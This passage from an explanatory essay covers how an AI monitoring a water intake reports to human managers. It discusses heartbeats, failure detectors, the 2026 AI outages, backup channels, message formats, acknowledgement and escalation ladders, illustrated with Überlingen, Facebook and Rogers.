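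Both devices can miss a partial failure. FirstEnergy's server kept running between 14:14 and 14:41 with its alarm program stalled, so a heartbeat from the server would have continued. To detect such failures, software teams write an alert rule whose condition is always true, so the monitoring system keeps sending a test alert along the route a real one would take. A separate service pages someone when the test alert fails to arrive. Users of Prometheus, an open-source monitoring program, commonly call this alert Watchdog. The separate service has to run on other equipment and reach people by another channel, or the same fault may stop it too.

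For an AI, the test has to go through the model. Every few minutes, the intake's software could give the model stored readings from a known contamination and check that it produces a request to close the intake. The request would be marked as a test so that it doesn't interrupt the manager. This would catch a model that still replies but no longer recognises contamination, perhaps because its supplier has changed it. The test would miss a dead sensor because it uses stored readings, so the heartbeat should also include the age of the oldest live reading. These frequent tests also don't check the last stretch of the path, so an occasional test should go all the way to the manager's phone.

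### Why no timeout can be certain

Unless the network guarantees a maximum delay, no timeout can distinguish a slow link from a dead one with certainty. If the console waits 30 seconds for a heartbeat, it cannot tell one that will arrive a second later from one that was never sent. Waiting 60 seconds leaves the same problem for a heartbeat that takes 61.

In the 1990s the computer scientists Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg worked out what a failure detector can still achieve under this limit. They described detectors by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every machine that has crashed, and accuracy restricts its suspicion of machines that are still running. A detector can trivially achieve completeness by suspecting every machine, or accuracy by suspecting none. Chandra and Toueg proved that a group of machines can reach agreement even with a detector that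 makes infinitely many mistakes, provided that a majority of the machines keep working and the detector eventually stops suspecting at least one working machine for good.

Their detectors can withdraw a suspicion when a late message arrives, and an escalation path needs to be able to do the same. The console can display "No contact for 40 seconds" as a fact, but "AI failed" would be a guess. Any action the system takes because of a suspicion must also be tolerable if the suspicion is wrong.

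### How many misses to allow

Suppose the heartbeats come every 10 seconds and the console declares a failure after three misses in a row. If the network loses 5% of messages independently of one another, the chance of losing any given three in a row is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If a storm raises the loss to 40%, the chance is 0.4³, or 6.4%.

Because the software sends 8,640 heartbeats a day, even a 0.0125% probability of losing three in a row produces regular false alarms. A false alarm occurs whenever three losses follow a message that got through, so at 5% loss the manager can expect 8,640 × 0.95 × 0.05³, or about one a day. At 40% loss the figure is 8,640 × 0.6 × 0.4³, or about 330 a day. That is about one every four minutes, so few managers would leave the warning on through a storm.

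Allowing more missed heartbeats before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays true ones. At 5% loss, allowing a fourth miss cuts false alarms to about one in 20 days. At 40% loss, it takes ten misses to cut them to roughly one every two days, and the console then needs up to 100 seconds, instead of 30, to detect that the AI has stopped. Sending a heartbeat every three seconds would bring the delay for ten misses back to 30 seconds, but it would add traffic to a degraded link and would work only if the losses were independent.

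Lost alerts are rarely independent of one another, because the causes of loss last for a while. A crowded mobile mast stays crowded, and a router that has lost one route needs time to find another. OpenAI (2026) described a long disruption on 23 July 2026, when failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic into and out of one region. The trouble began at 7:44 a.m. and seemed to be over at 11:16. Then the provider's automatic protection against malicious floods of traffic set off a second wave, and the affected services did not all recover until about 2:26 p.m.

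A link can lose 5% of its messages by going dead for exactly one minute 72 times a day. Each dead minute blocks six heartbeats in a row, so the three-miss rule now produces 72 alarms a day instead of one. Requiring a fourth miss, which was so effective against independent losses, would still leave all 72 alarms, while requiring a seventh would eliminate them. To choose the number of misses, the designer has to know how long the interruptions last, which can't be determined from the average loss rate.

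It is debatable whether these 72 alarms are false. The AI was running the whole time, but for a minute no alert could have reached the manager. The console can reasonably show every lost minute and call a technician only for longer outages.

An adaptive detector sets its timeout from the gaps it has recently measured between heartbeats. Chandra and Toueg described a simple version that lengthens a machine's timeout each time the detector wrongly suspects that machine. A later design, the accrual detector, replaces the yes-or-no result with a level of suspicion, φ = −log₁₀ *P*, where *P* is the probability, estimated from recent gaps, that a heartbeat would still arrive after a silence that long. Declaring a failure at φ = 1 would be a mistake about one time in ten, and at φ = 3 about one time in a thousand. The console could turn a light amber at φ = 1 and page a technician at φ = 3.

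An adaptive timeout spares the manager false alarms in a storm by waiting longer, but that is also when a real failure would matter most. If the link deteriorates slowly, the timeout can also increase without anyone having decided that it should. It therefore needs a maximum based on how long the river can safely go unwatched. If the utility can accept five minutes, the console gives a warning after five minutes without a heartbeat, however bad the network has been.

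### When the AI service itself goes silent

Many organisations run their software on their own premises but rent the model from a supplier, so the software can keep sending normal heartbeats while the model is unreachable. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) all had trouble. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

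Most of the times in the table come from the companies' own status records. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's record, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's. For SpaceXAI, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start time, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the duration. The causes are those the companies gave publicly.

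| Service | Start on the record (Pacific time) | End | Cause according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:26 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure problem |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 a.m. | about 10:07 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:58 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

Anthropic and OpenAI reported "elevated errors", which means that some requests still succeeded, so a single test request might have given a false all-clear. Recovery was also uneven. OpenAI warned in its status entry that some people who control Codex, its coding tool, from a phone might have to pair the phone again, so the service could be back while the link to the person was still broken.

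The companies have not established a common cause. The best evidence for one concerns Claude and Grok, which began having trouble within minutes of each other. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by its Memphis outage. Anthropic is a partner, having agreed in May to use all the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). One fault could plausibly have disabled both services, but Anthropic has not named Memphis as the source, and it also rents capacity elsewhere. If Anthropic does occupy all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, and SpaceXAI did not specify which machines failed.

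The case for including OpenAI is weaker. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) puts the start of the routing error at about 7:43, more than an hour after the others. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, some X users guessed that people locked out of Claude and Grok had crowded into ChatGPT. The order of events fits that guess, but a routing error is not an overload, and the article gives no traffic figures. Early suspicion also fell on shared cloud and network companies, but Cloudflare told ITPro its services were working normally, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime.

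Whatever the cause, all three companies had open incidents between 7:58 and 9:16. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes software that switches to another supplier when one fails. Such software could have tried all three in those 78 minutes and received errors from each.

Disruptions to single services are far more frequent. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports figures that Ookla, a network-measurement company, compiled from Downdetector, a site where the public reports problems. Between January and March 2026, Ookla counted 51 major disruption days on leading AI platforms, up from six in the same months a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. A day qualifies if reports exceed ten times the service's normal daily volume. Because the counts are based on complaints, they don't show how long a service was down or how many requests failed. A service that gains many users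 may generate more reports from an equally bad fault, and automated programs don't file reports when they get errors. The counts are therefore poor evidence about which supplier to choose, though they are good evidence that a utility should plan for its AI to become unavailable.

Public notices are also too slow to serve as a heartbeat. Duke IT's *AI* (2026), a notice to Duke University users, confirmed at 2:33 p.m. Eastern time that the OpenAI trouble was over, 98 minutes after OpenAI had marked it resolved. That delay is harmless for students, but a utility needs to send the model its own test requests, and enough of them to reveal a partial failure.

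### What the operator's screen should show

FirstEnergy's operators took a screen without new alarms as a sign of a healthy grid. To prevent the same mistake, the intake's console should show an all-clear only while recent evidence supports it, and the all-clear should disappear by itself when the evidence gets old. Four conditions need different displays:

- The AI is working on current data: "No contamination suspected. Last full test 2 minutes ago. Oldest reading 15 seconds old."
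- Contact is uncertain: "No contact with the AI for 40 seconds. Last assessment at 14:16."
- The AI is absent: "AI monitoring unavailable since 14:17. Check the river readings yourself."
- The inputs are stale: "Cloudiness reading is 25 minutes old. AI assessment withdrawn."

The manager learns from the third message which job has come back to a human, and the message should lead straight to the manual procedure for that job. The fourth message matters because a model given old readings will keep classifying the river as clean with no drop in confidence.

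The console should calculate each reading's age from when the sensor took it. The time of the last screen refresh is not a reliable guide, as the scrolling chart paper in Ohio showed. Old values should turn grey or disappear, because a number in its usual place and colour looks current. If the console freezes, its messages freeze too, so it needs a clock with a moving second hand and a heartbeat signal that another device checks.

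A change to "unavailable" should trigger a tone and alert the manager and the technicians at the same time. In Ohio, the pages went only to the technicians. Technicians should not call the repair finished until a new test alert has appeared on the manager's console. That check would have revealed the frozen alarm program at 15:08.

When an outside caller describes something that the screen does not show, the operator should suspect a fault in the alerting system as well as a mistake by the caller, and send a test alert at once. FirstEnergy's control room received its first such call at 14:32, when the three lines that later hit trees were still in service.

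## Getting a message through a damaged network

A console that shows "No contact with the AI" prompts the manager to check the river by hand. But the AI may still be running, unable to deliver a request to close the intake. Somebody has to choose another route for that request before the storm. Soldiers and emergency services do this with a PACE plan, an ordered list of four ways to communicate: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The American military devised the method, according to the State of Indiana's *Communications PACE Planning Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)*, a template for the state's agencies.

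### The PACE list and its triggers

The primary channel is the one people use every day, and the alternate is a common but less convenient substitute. The contingency channel may be slow or unreliable but can still get a message through. The emergency channel is the last resort. Domestic Preparedness gives the example of everyday radios, then a different radio system, then satellite phones, then a runner.

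Planners also have to decide when to move down the list. CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023) refers to these decision points as triggers. It also calls for working equipment and trained users at both ends of every channel, and it rules out using the same path twice. For example, email, Facebook and texting would all fail together if they ran over cellular data on one phone.

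CISA leaves the triggers to each organisation. Software can apply exact ones, so a plan for the river intake might look like this:

| Level | Channel | Trigger for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | App on the manager's phone, over mobile data | No delivery receipt after 1 minute |
| Alternate | Automated call to the manager's landline | No answer after 2 minutes of calling |
| Contingency | Satellite messenger at the manager's home | No reply after 5 minutes |
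| Emergency | A worker at the plant drives to the manager | None |

Eight minutes pass before anyone gets into a car. If the request allows ten minutes for a reply and the drive takes twenty, the emergency channel is too slow for this decision, although it could still bring the manager to the plant. CISA accepts that some organisations lack four workable channels and that their emergency level may be no communications at all. In that case, the fallback action at the intake is to close the valve.

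PACE suits people who operate one radio at a time. Software can send the same request over the first three channels at once, which saves up to three minutes, but the copies add traffic to crowded links and interrupt the manager three times. A sensible compromise is to send urgent approval requests on every channel and try the channels in order for everything else. Either way, the manager has to keep the satellite messenger switched on and within earshot. CISA also tells planners to consider incoming and outgoing messages separately, because a place with poor coverage may allow one but not the other.

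A plan also has to keep working through a long outage. MITRE's *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (2026) points to the hacking campaigns Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon as evidence that America's adversaries can keep access to infrastructure spanning whole regions. A backup that a utility chose for a six-hour power cut may have to work for a week. The contact list has to survive too, so PNNL, an American national laboratory, recommends keeping it offline and printing it regularly.

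### What each channel can carry

The table compares the usual candidates. Actual performance varies with the equipment and the place.

| Channel | Bandwidth | Delay | Power | Shared dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile data | Full reports, charts and photographs | Under a second, much longer under congestion | Phone battery; mast batteries last for hours | Mast, its cable, the carrier's core network |
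| Text message | 160 characters | Usually seconds, sometimes hours | Same as mobile data | Same mast, and often the same core |
| Landline | Speech, about 150 words a minute | None once someone answers | Copper lines draw power from the exchange; fibre phones need power at home | Exchange, street cables, sometimes the mobile carrier's core |
| Two-way radio | Speech or slow data | Almost none within range | Batteries or a generator | Repeater sites, which may share a mast with mobile phones |
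| Satellite | Short messages or broadband, depending on the terminal | From a fraction of a second to minutes | Battery or generator at the terminal | Clear sky, ground stations, the operator's software |
| Human messenger | Anything on paper or a memory stick | Travel time | Fuel | Passable roads, spare staff |

Bandwidth limits what the manager can see. On a radio link that carries 300 bits a second, a short text takes about four seconds to send, while a 200-kilobyte chart of sensor readings takes about an hour and a half. CISA points out that people on a good link can clear up a vague message with a quick call, but on a slow one every question delays the action. The sender therefore has to include everything the recipient needs in the first message.

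Priority calling services can partly overcome congestion. In the United States, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) gives approved callers priority on landlines, and the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) does the same on mobile networks. Callers identify themselves by dialling a special number or prefix. Both services are free, and CISA encourages organisations that run critical infrastructure to enrol, according to The Gazette. Priority puts a call ahead of others competing for the same capacity, but it cannot restore a mast that has no power, and the manager may still be on another call. The services developed around voice calls made by staff, so a utility should check whether its automated calls qualify.

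A call also needs every link along the route to work at the same moment. With store-and-forward delivery, each relay keeps the message until the next link opens, as happens when a text waits for a phone that is out of range. Suppose a request has to cross three links, each of which works in 20% of minutes, at random. All three work at once in only 0.8% of minutes (0.2³), so a caller who tries once a minute waits about two hours on average. A stored message takes an average of five minutes per link, or about 15 minutes in total, but the sender can't be sure when it will arrive. A request sent at 02:10 might not reach the manager until breakfast, so it needs an expiry time after which relays and recipients discard it.

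### Why backups fail together

If two channels each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at the same time only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But most pairs of channels are exposed to common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several channels that the designer had treated as independent.

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate how shared causes of failure affect a pair of channels. The model divides a channel's failures into a share, β, that disables both channels at once and a remainder that affects only one. If each channel fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)². With *p* at 10% and β at 30%, the result is 0.03 + 0.07², or about 3.5%, which is three and a half times the 1% expected if the channels failed independently.

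The shared failures account for 3 of the 3.5 percentage points, so adding a third channel with the same weakness only reduces the chance that all three fail to 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 3%. Separating the original two channels helps more. If the utility can reduce β to 10%, perhaps by giving each channel its own power supply, the chance that both fail drops to 0.01 + 0.09², or about 1.8%.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared fault always disables every channel. Few organisations can measure their own β, because joint failures are rare and the value changes with the weather. In the invented intake example, the link is down for 30% of storm time. If a second channel is down just as often, and 80% of each channel's downtime comes from storm faults that disable both, then both are down for 0.24 + 0.06², or about 24% of the storm. If the failures were independent, both would be down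 for 9% of it.

Looking for shared faults is usually more productive than arguing about β. For each channel, the designer lists the power source, mast, cable route, company, login system, device and person it depends on. Anything listed under two channels could take down both if it fails or is shut down for scheduled work.

### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane under Zurich's control were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. In Karlsruhe, a neighbouring control centre, an ordinary conflict alert that compares flight paths detected the danger. The Karlsruhe controllers could not reach the one person with the authority to direct the aircraft. An AI that warns another organisation also depends on a working link to the person who can act.

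*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the evening. In Zurich, one controller was moving between two workstations while his colleague rested, an arrangement management had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, and its visual conflict alert was off. They also asked to switch off the main telephone system. The controller refused because he needed it, but he agreed when a departing system manager asked again a few minutes later.

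From 21:23 the controller had only a backup telephone system, and it was faulty. The BFU calls the fault a technical defect, while FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* attributes it to incorrect programming. His seven attempts to phone the airport at Friedrichshafen about a late arrival drew his attention away from the two aircraft.

The alert in Karlsruhe went off at 21:33:24, just over two minutes before the collision. From 21:33:36 to 21:34:45 the controllers there tried the direct line to Zurich eleven times, even using its priority button. They heard a busy signal and later a ringing tone. Nobody had told them the line was off. Zurich's manual required a warning to neighbouring centres but did not assign the task to anyone.

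By 21:34:37 the main telephone system was working again, but nobody told the Zurich controller. The system then recorded three calls from Karlsruhe, none of which he answered. He had now noticed the conflict himself, and at 21:34:49 he told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance devices on board instructed the jet's crew to climb and the cargo plane's crew to descend. The jet's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board both aircraft.

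Karlsruhe had two other channels. The agreement between the centres listed a public telephone number for Zurich, which the controllers had no time to try. They could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the Zurich controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU concludes that Karlsruhe did everything it could, and that a broadcast would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

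That is a fair judgement of the people, but under the plan they had to improvise. If they had been required to try the public number after two failed calls, they would have done so with well over a minute left before the collision. This might not have saved anyone, because the Zurich controller was overloaded and the phone system he was using was defective. To preserve the required separation, he would have had to order the descent by 21:33:49, 13 seconds after Karlsruhe began calling, although a somewhat later warning could still have prevented the collision.

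The BFU does not list the telephones among the causes of the accident, but it recommended that incoming calls switch automatically to the backup when the main system is off. For the intake, a technician who disconnects a channel should also have to mark it as unavailable in the AI's contact list. The software could then skip that channel instead of trying a dead line for two minutes.

### Facebook and Rogers: repairing the network they depended on

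Facebook lost its network on 4 October 2021 during routine maintenance. A command meant to assess the links between its data centres disconnected them, and Engadget reported that an audit tool had failed to stop the command because of a bug. Facebook (2021) explained that its DNS servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, kept running. But the sites that housed them withdrew their routes from the internet when they lost the connection, so nobody could find the servers.

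The engineers lost their normal access to the data centres. They also lost many of the tools they used to investigate outages, because those tools needed DNS. Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate route for managing equipment when the main one fails, was down too. The company resorted to human messengers and sent engineers to the buildings.

Even this channel had a hidden dependency on physical access to the sites. Facebook's vice-president of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, said "They're hard to get into," according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*. The routers inside were also designed to be difficult to modify, even for someone standing next to them. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*. An emergency plan that ends with somebody driving to a site therefore has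 to give that person the keys and permission to use them.

More than 12 million customers of Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, lost service on 8 July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the national regulator, traces the outage to a filter that staff deleted at 4:43 a.m. during an upgrade. Routing data flooded the core routers, which began to fail within two minutes. The mobile and fixed-line networks shared that core, so a customer who had a Rogers mobile as backup for a Rogers landline lost both.

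The company's own staff were in the same position because they used Rogers phones and internet connections to talk to one another. The network for managing the equipment also ran over the core that had crashed, and the operations centre had no connection from another supplier. Rogers had to send people to the routers, and it sent SIM cards from rival carriers to remote sites so that staff there could communicate. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, partly because engineers could not see the error logs at first. They had also made several changes that night and did not know which one to undo.

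Organizations outside Rogers also learned of the failure late. Rogers warned the companies that run the 911 emergency network at 8:39, nearly four hours after the failure. Pelmorex, which distributes public alerts in Canada, heard about it from the media and contacted Rogers at 9:25.

Many customers could not reach 911 because the masts were still transmitting, so their phones did not automatically switch to a working rival network. A PACE trigger based on signal strength would have failed in the same way. The intake's software should move to the next channel when a message fails to reach the manager's phone, even if the signal is strong.

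Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its incident teams backup communications from other companies. A SIM card from a second carrier removes the dependence on one carrier's core network, which failed that day. It helps less in a regional power cut, when different carriers' masts may run out of battery at about the same time.

### What the message has to contain

A message that has to cross a narrow link, possibly by several routes and after a long delay, should make sense by itself. An approval request needs eight pieces of information to do that.

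- The observation, with the date and clock time of the sensor reading. "Ten minutes ago" becomes false while the message waits in a queue.
- The proposed action, in a form that a yes or no can settle.
- The confidence and its basis. A bare "80%" gives the manager nothing to check, while "2 of 3 sensors" invites a question about the third.
- The reply deadline, also as a clock time.
- The consequence of silence. The manager needs to know whether doing nothing will leave the intake open or close it.
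- The expiry time, after which nobody should act on the message. It can be later than the deadline, because a refusal that arrives just after the intake has closed may still be a good reason to reopen it.
- A unique number, which links the reply to the request and exposes duplicates sent over other channels.
- Proof of origin, since a sender can forge the number that appears on a text message.

Proof of origin is hard to fit into a text message, because a common type of digital signature takes up 64 of the 140 bytes available. A printed sheet of one-time codes, one for each message number, takes less space in the message. If each code has four characters from a set of 32, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing the right one. The code does not protect the wording, though, so someone who intercepts a genuine message could change "close" to "open" and keep the code. An app that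 calculates a short code from the whole text would detect the change. The manager's reply also needs a code, because a forged refusal would keep the intake open.

#### Public warnings and AI agents

Emergency agencies already have a standard format for warnings, the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), which the standards body OASIS maintains. Developers proposed formats for AI agents in 2026. Liang and colleagues describe one, a package containing the reason for contacting a person, the context and the input required. The message itself has a type, a one-line summary, a detailed body and a set of possible actions.

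| Information | CAP | Liang and colleagues' format |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and time | Event, description, time sent, expected onset | Summary and body; no time field |
| Proposed action | A standard response, such as "Evacuate", with instructions | Options such as "Approve" or "Reject" |
| Confidence and basis | One of five terms, such as "Likely"; basis in free text | No separate field |
| Reply deadline | No separate field | No separate field |
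| Consequence of silence | No separate field | No separate field |
| Expiry time | Yes | No separate field |
| Unique number | Yes | Yes, in the reply |
| Proof of origin | Sender's identifier and an optional digital signature | No separate field |

The differences reflect what each format is for. CAP mainly carries warnings to many people who will not reply, so it has an expiry time but no reply deadline. Liang and colleagues assume a working chat service that can show buttons and a long explanation. An agent could write a deadline into the message body, but software can act on the deadline more reliably if it has its own field. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* sets a deadline for approval tasks and gives the reviewer the AI's confidence.

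An AI's message should also include two features of CAP. CAP labels each warning as actual, an exercise or a test, which would keep the intake's test alerts from being mistaken for real ones. It also lets an update or cancellation refer to the original message by number, so an AI that changes its assessment can withdraw the earlier request. CAP's terms for confidence are less useful because "Likely" covers everything above about 50%.

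### From 300 words to one text

On a good link, the intake AI might send this invented explanation, which is exactly 300 words long:

> At 02:10 the oil reading at the river intake rose from 0.02 to 0.31 milligrams per litre, above the alarm limit of 0.10. The sensor 400 metres upstream showed a similar rise at 01:58, while the one on the far bank still reads normal. The twelve-minute delay matches the speed of the river, so fuel oil is probably drifting down the near bank. The estimated probability of contamination is 80%. The main alternative explanation is mud, because heavy rain since midnight has stirred up the riverbed. On 3 March muddy water produced high readings at both near-bank sensors for two hours, but laboratory samples that day were clean. Tonight's water is less cloudy than it was then, which makes oil more likely. However, the upstream sensor is nine days overdue for calibration,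 and without its reading the estimate falls to 55%. The recommended action is to close the intake now and draw on the reservoir, which holds about nine hours of supply at present demand. Closing takes four minutes, but reopening takes forty because workers must flush the screens first. If the intake stays open and the water contains oil, the treatment filters will clog by about 02:35, and cleaning them could put the plant out of service for several days. The nearest technician who could take a sample is fifty minutes away, and floodwater covers the access road. A fuel depot three kilometres upstream lost power at 00:50 and has not answered two calls. The fire service has reported no spill. Please approve or refuse the closure by 02:20. If no authorised person replies by then, the intake will close automatically and the reservoir will take over. This request expires at 02:40, when a new assessment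 based on later readings will replace it.

This is about 1,750 characters. A phone network would split it into 12 linked texts, and the manager's phone needs all of them to reassemble it. If each has a 90% chance of arriving, independently and without retries, the whole explanation arrives only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). The following version fits into one text of 155 characters:

> 417, 8 Nov 02:10: OIL? at river intake, 2 of 3 sensors, 55-80% likely. CLOSE? 9h reserve. Text 417 Y/N by 02:20. No reply=auto close. Void 02:40. Code K7QM

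The message contains all eight pieces of information, and the manager can see from the nine hours of reserve that the utility can close the intake without immediately running short. But most of the reasoning is missing. The manager no longer learns that mud caused the same readings in March, or that the 55–80% range comes from doubts about one sensor. The message also omits the silent fuel depot and the damage that oil would do to the filters. A manager who remembers the March false alarm may still think of mud, but a new one probably won't.

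The loss is tolerable for this decision because the utility can reopen the intake in forty minutes. If closing the intake would cut off a hospital's only supply, the manager would be taking a serious risk on the AI's word by acting on the same text.

The utility should decide in advance what to cut. A language model that shortens its own explanation during the storm might keep the 80% and drop the 55%, which would make the case for closing look stronger than it is. A fixed template with a slot for each end of the range prevents that. If the model supplies only one figure, the software can print a question mark in the empty slot.

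## Confirming that someone has taken charge

The duty manager reads request 417 at 02:15, remembers the muddy water in March and texts back a refusal, but the network loses it. At 02:20 the software at the river intake has received no reply and closes the valve, while the manager believes it is still open. The software could confirm every reply it receives, but the network can lose the confirmation too, leaving the manager unsure whether the refusal arrived.

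### The two generals problem

Computer scientists have studied this difficulty since the 1970s. They usually call it the two generals problem, a name the database researcher Jim Gray gave it in 1978. Two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at the same time and lose if only one attacks. One has to tell the other when to attack, but the enemy may capture any messenger who crosses the valley.

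No finite exchange of messages can make both generals certain that they agree. Suppose *n* messages were enough, so that both generals attack once all *n* have arrived. The general who sends the last message never learns whether it got through, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the last message is lost, because otherwise his ally would attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and *n* − 1 would be enough. The same reasoning removes each earlier message in turn, until both generals attack at the same hour without exchanging any messages, which is impossible because the second general never learned the hour.

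Sending more messages can still make a disagreement unlikely. If each text independently has a 10% chance of being lost, three copies of the manager's refusal will all go missing only 0.1% of the time. Some doubt always remains, so each side needs a rule, set in advance, for what to do when it is unsure.

The software already has a rule for silence, which is to close the intake if no valid reply has arrived by 02:20. A refusal that arrives at 02:21 is late, even if the manager sent it at 02:15. The manager's rule could be to assume that the intake will close on time unless the software confirms that it will stay open. Under these two rules, a lost approval does no harm, because silence leads to the same action. A lost refusal closes the intake against the manager's wishes, but the missing confirmation gives the manager a reason to try another channel. If only the confirmation is lost, the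 intake stays open as the manager wanted, though the manager wrongly assumes for a while that it has closed and the reservoir is draining. The software would do the same thing whether or not its confirmation arrived, so the exchange can stop there.

### Four meanings of acknowledgement

A reply of "OK" can mean that a message reached a phone, that somebody looked at it, that they understood it, or that they will deal with it, and each of these needs separate evidence.

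| Meaning | Practice that secures it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The phone returns an automatic receipt | The phone is in another room |
| Read | The recipient presses a button or types the message number | The recipient presses it half asleep |
| Understood | The recipient repeats the content and the sender checks it | The recipient expects a colleague to act |
| Taken on | A named person accepts the task and gives a time for the next report | That person loses contact |

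#### Repeat-back on power grids

Operators of the North American power grid routinely have to show that they have understood an instruction. Under COM-002, a NERC standard, a person who receives a spoken instruction to change the state of the grid must repeat it, though not necessarily word for word. The issuer then confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the instruction again. If the recipient doesn't respond or still doesn't understand, the issuer must take an alternative action.

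The standard is looser when one operator sends the same instruction to many recipients at once. The operator then has to verify only that at least one of them received it. This confirms that the message went out, but the operator still does not know which of the others will act on it.

A "Y" or "N" from the intake's manager is a weak form of repeat-back. Someone who has just woken up might read "CLOSE?" as "Is the intake already closed?" and answer "N". If the manager has to text "417 CLOSE" or "417 OPEN", the reply contains the decision. The longer wording would make the 155-character request two characters too long for a single text, but dropping the word "auto" makes room. The software can then repeat the decision back: "417 OPEN received 02:16. Intake stays open." The manager has four minutes to correct a mistake.

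#### Critical results in hospitals

Hospital laboratories phone the ward when a test result suggests that a patient may be in immediate danger. The nurse or doctor who answers writes the result down and reads it back. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) used read-back to check 822 telephone reports from laboratories and caught 29 errors, or 3.5%.

Reading back a test result helps ensure that it was heard correctly, and closed-loop reporting is meant to ensure that someone acts on it. The laboratory records who took the result and when. Hospital policy sets a time limit and names the next person to call if the doctor who ordered the test doesn't answer. In the strictest version, the case stays open until a clinician records what they did about the result.

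An opened message can be weak evidence that someone will act on it, so counting opened messages can be a poor way to measure a system's success. Singh and colleagues (2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Clinicians opened about 82% of them. After four weeks, 7.3% of the opened alerts still had no timely follow-up, compared with 9.7% of the unopened ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients missed follow-up far less often when the radiologist had also spoken to someone directly, but the study was observational, and radiologists may simply have phoned about the most alarming scans.

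### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of people to contact, with a rule for moving from one to the next. Written as an algorithm, it has five steps.

1. Page the first person over every available channel and start a timer.
2. If that person accepts the task, record their name, tell anyone else who has received a page, and stop paging.
3. If they decline or the time runs out, page the next person, but leave the earlier request open in case of a late reply.
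4. If the person who accepted neither decides nor reports back by an agreed time, withdraw the task from them and resume at the next name.
5. If the list or the deadline runs out, take the fallback action and tell everyone on the list.

A delivery receipt or an opened message doesn't stop the paging. Only an acceptance does.

#### Three people at the water utility

Suppose the utility lists three people who have authority to approve a closure. For simplicity, assume each has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes on a good link and otherwise doesn't answer. If the software pages them in turn at five-minute intervals, the chance of a reply is 90% by five minutes, 99% by ten (1 − 0.1²) and 99.9% by fifteen (1 − 0.1³). If it pages all three together, the chance is 99.9% by five minutes.

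Paging people in turn wakes an average of 1.11 people per request (1 + 0.1 + 0.01). At one request a week, that is about 58 interruptions a year, compared with 156 if everybody gets every page. The difference matters to people who already receive more alarms than they can handle.

These figures are for a working link. The table adds two cases in which a link is equally likely to be up or down for the full 15 minutes.

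| Arrangement | Reply by 5 minutes | By 10 minutes | By 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, good link | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Together, good link | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| In turn, one shared link that works half the time | 45% | 49.5% | 49.95% |
| Together, the same shared link | 49.95% | 49.95% | 49.95% |
| In turn, three independent links that each work half the time | 45% | 70% | 83% |

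With a shared link, every figure halves, and adding a fourth person would raise the fifteen-minute figure only from 49.95% to 49.995%. Losing the link is a common-cause failure, so, as with backup channels, separating the links helps more than adding names. The utility should check what its on-call staff have in common before it adds anyone to the list. Three managers who live in the same flooded valley, or who have all been up since the previous morning, aren't independent, even if their links are separate.

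The timer also has to fit the decision's deadline. Request 417 allows ten minutes, so with five-minute intervals the third person would get a page just as the valve closed. Three-minute intervals would leave that person four minutes to answer. But if replies take two minutes on average, the software would then page the second person 22% of the time instead of about 8%, often when the first was about to reply.

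#### Who has it?

If three people are paged at once, all three may reply, or none may because each assumes another will. In the veterans' clinics, the odds that a patient went without timely follow-up were about twice as high when an alert went to two clinicians as when it went to one. Other differences between those cases may explain part of the gap, but the result is a good reason not to assume that adding recipients always makes an alert safer.

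Software can prevent two people from owning the same task by assigning it to the person whose acceptance arrives first. Anyone who accepts waits for the software to confirm that the task is theirs before acting. If a damaged network loses that confirmation, the software will have recorded an owner and stopped paging, but nobody will be working on the task because its owner is still waiting.

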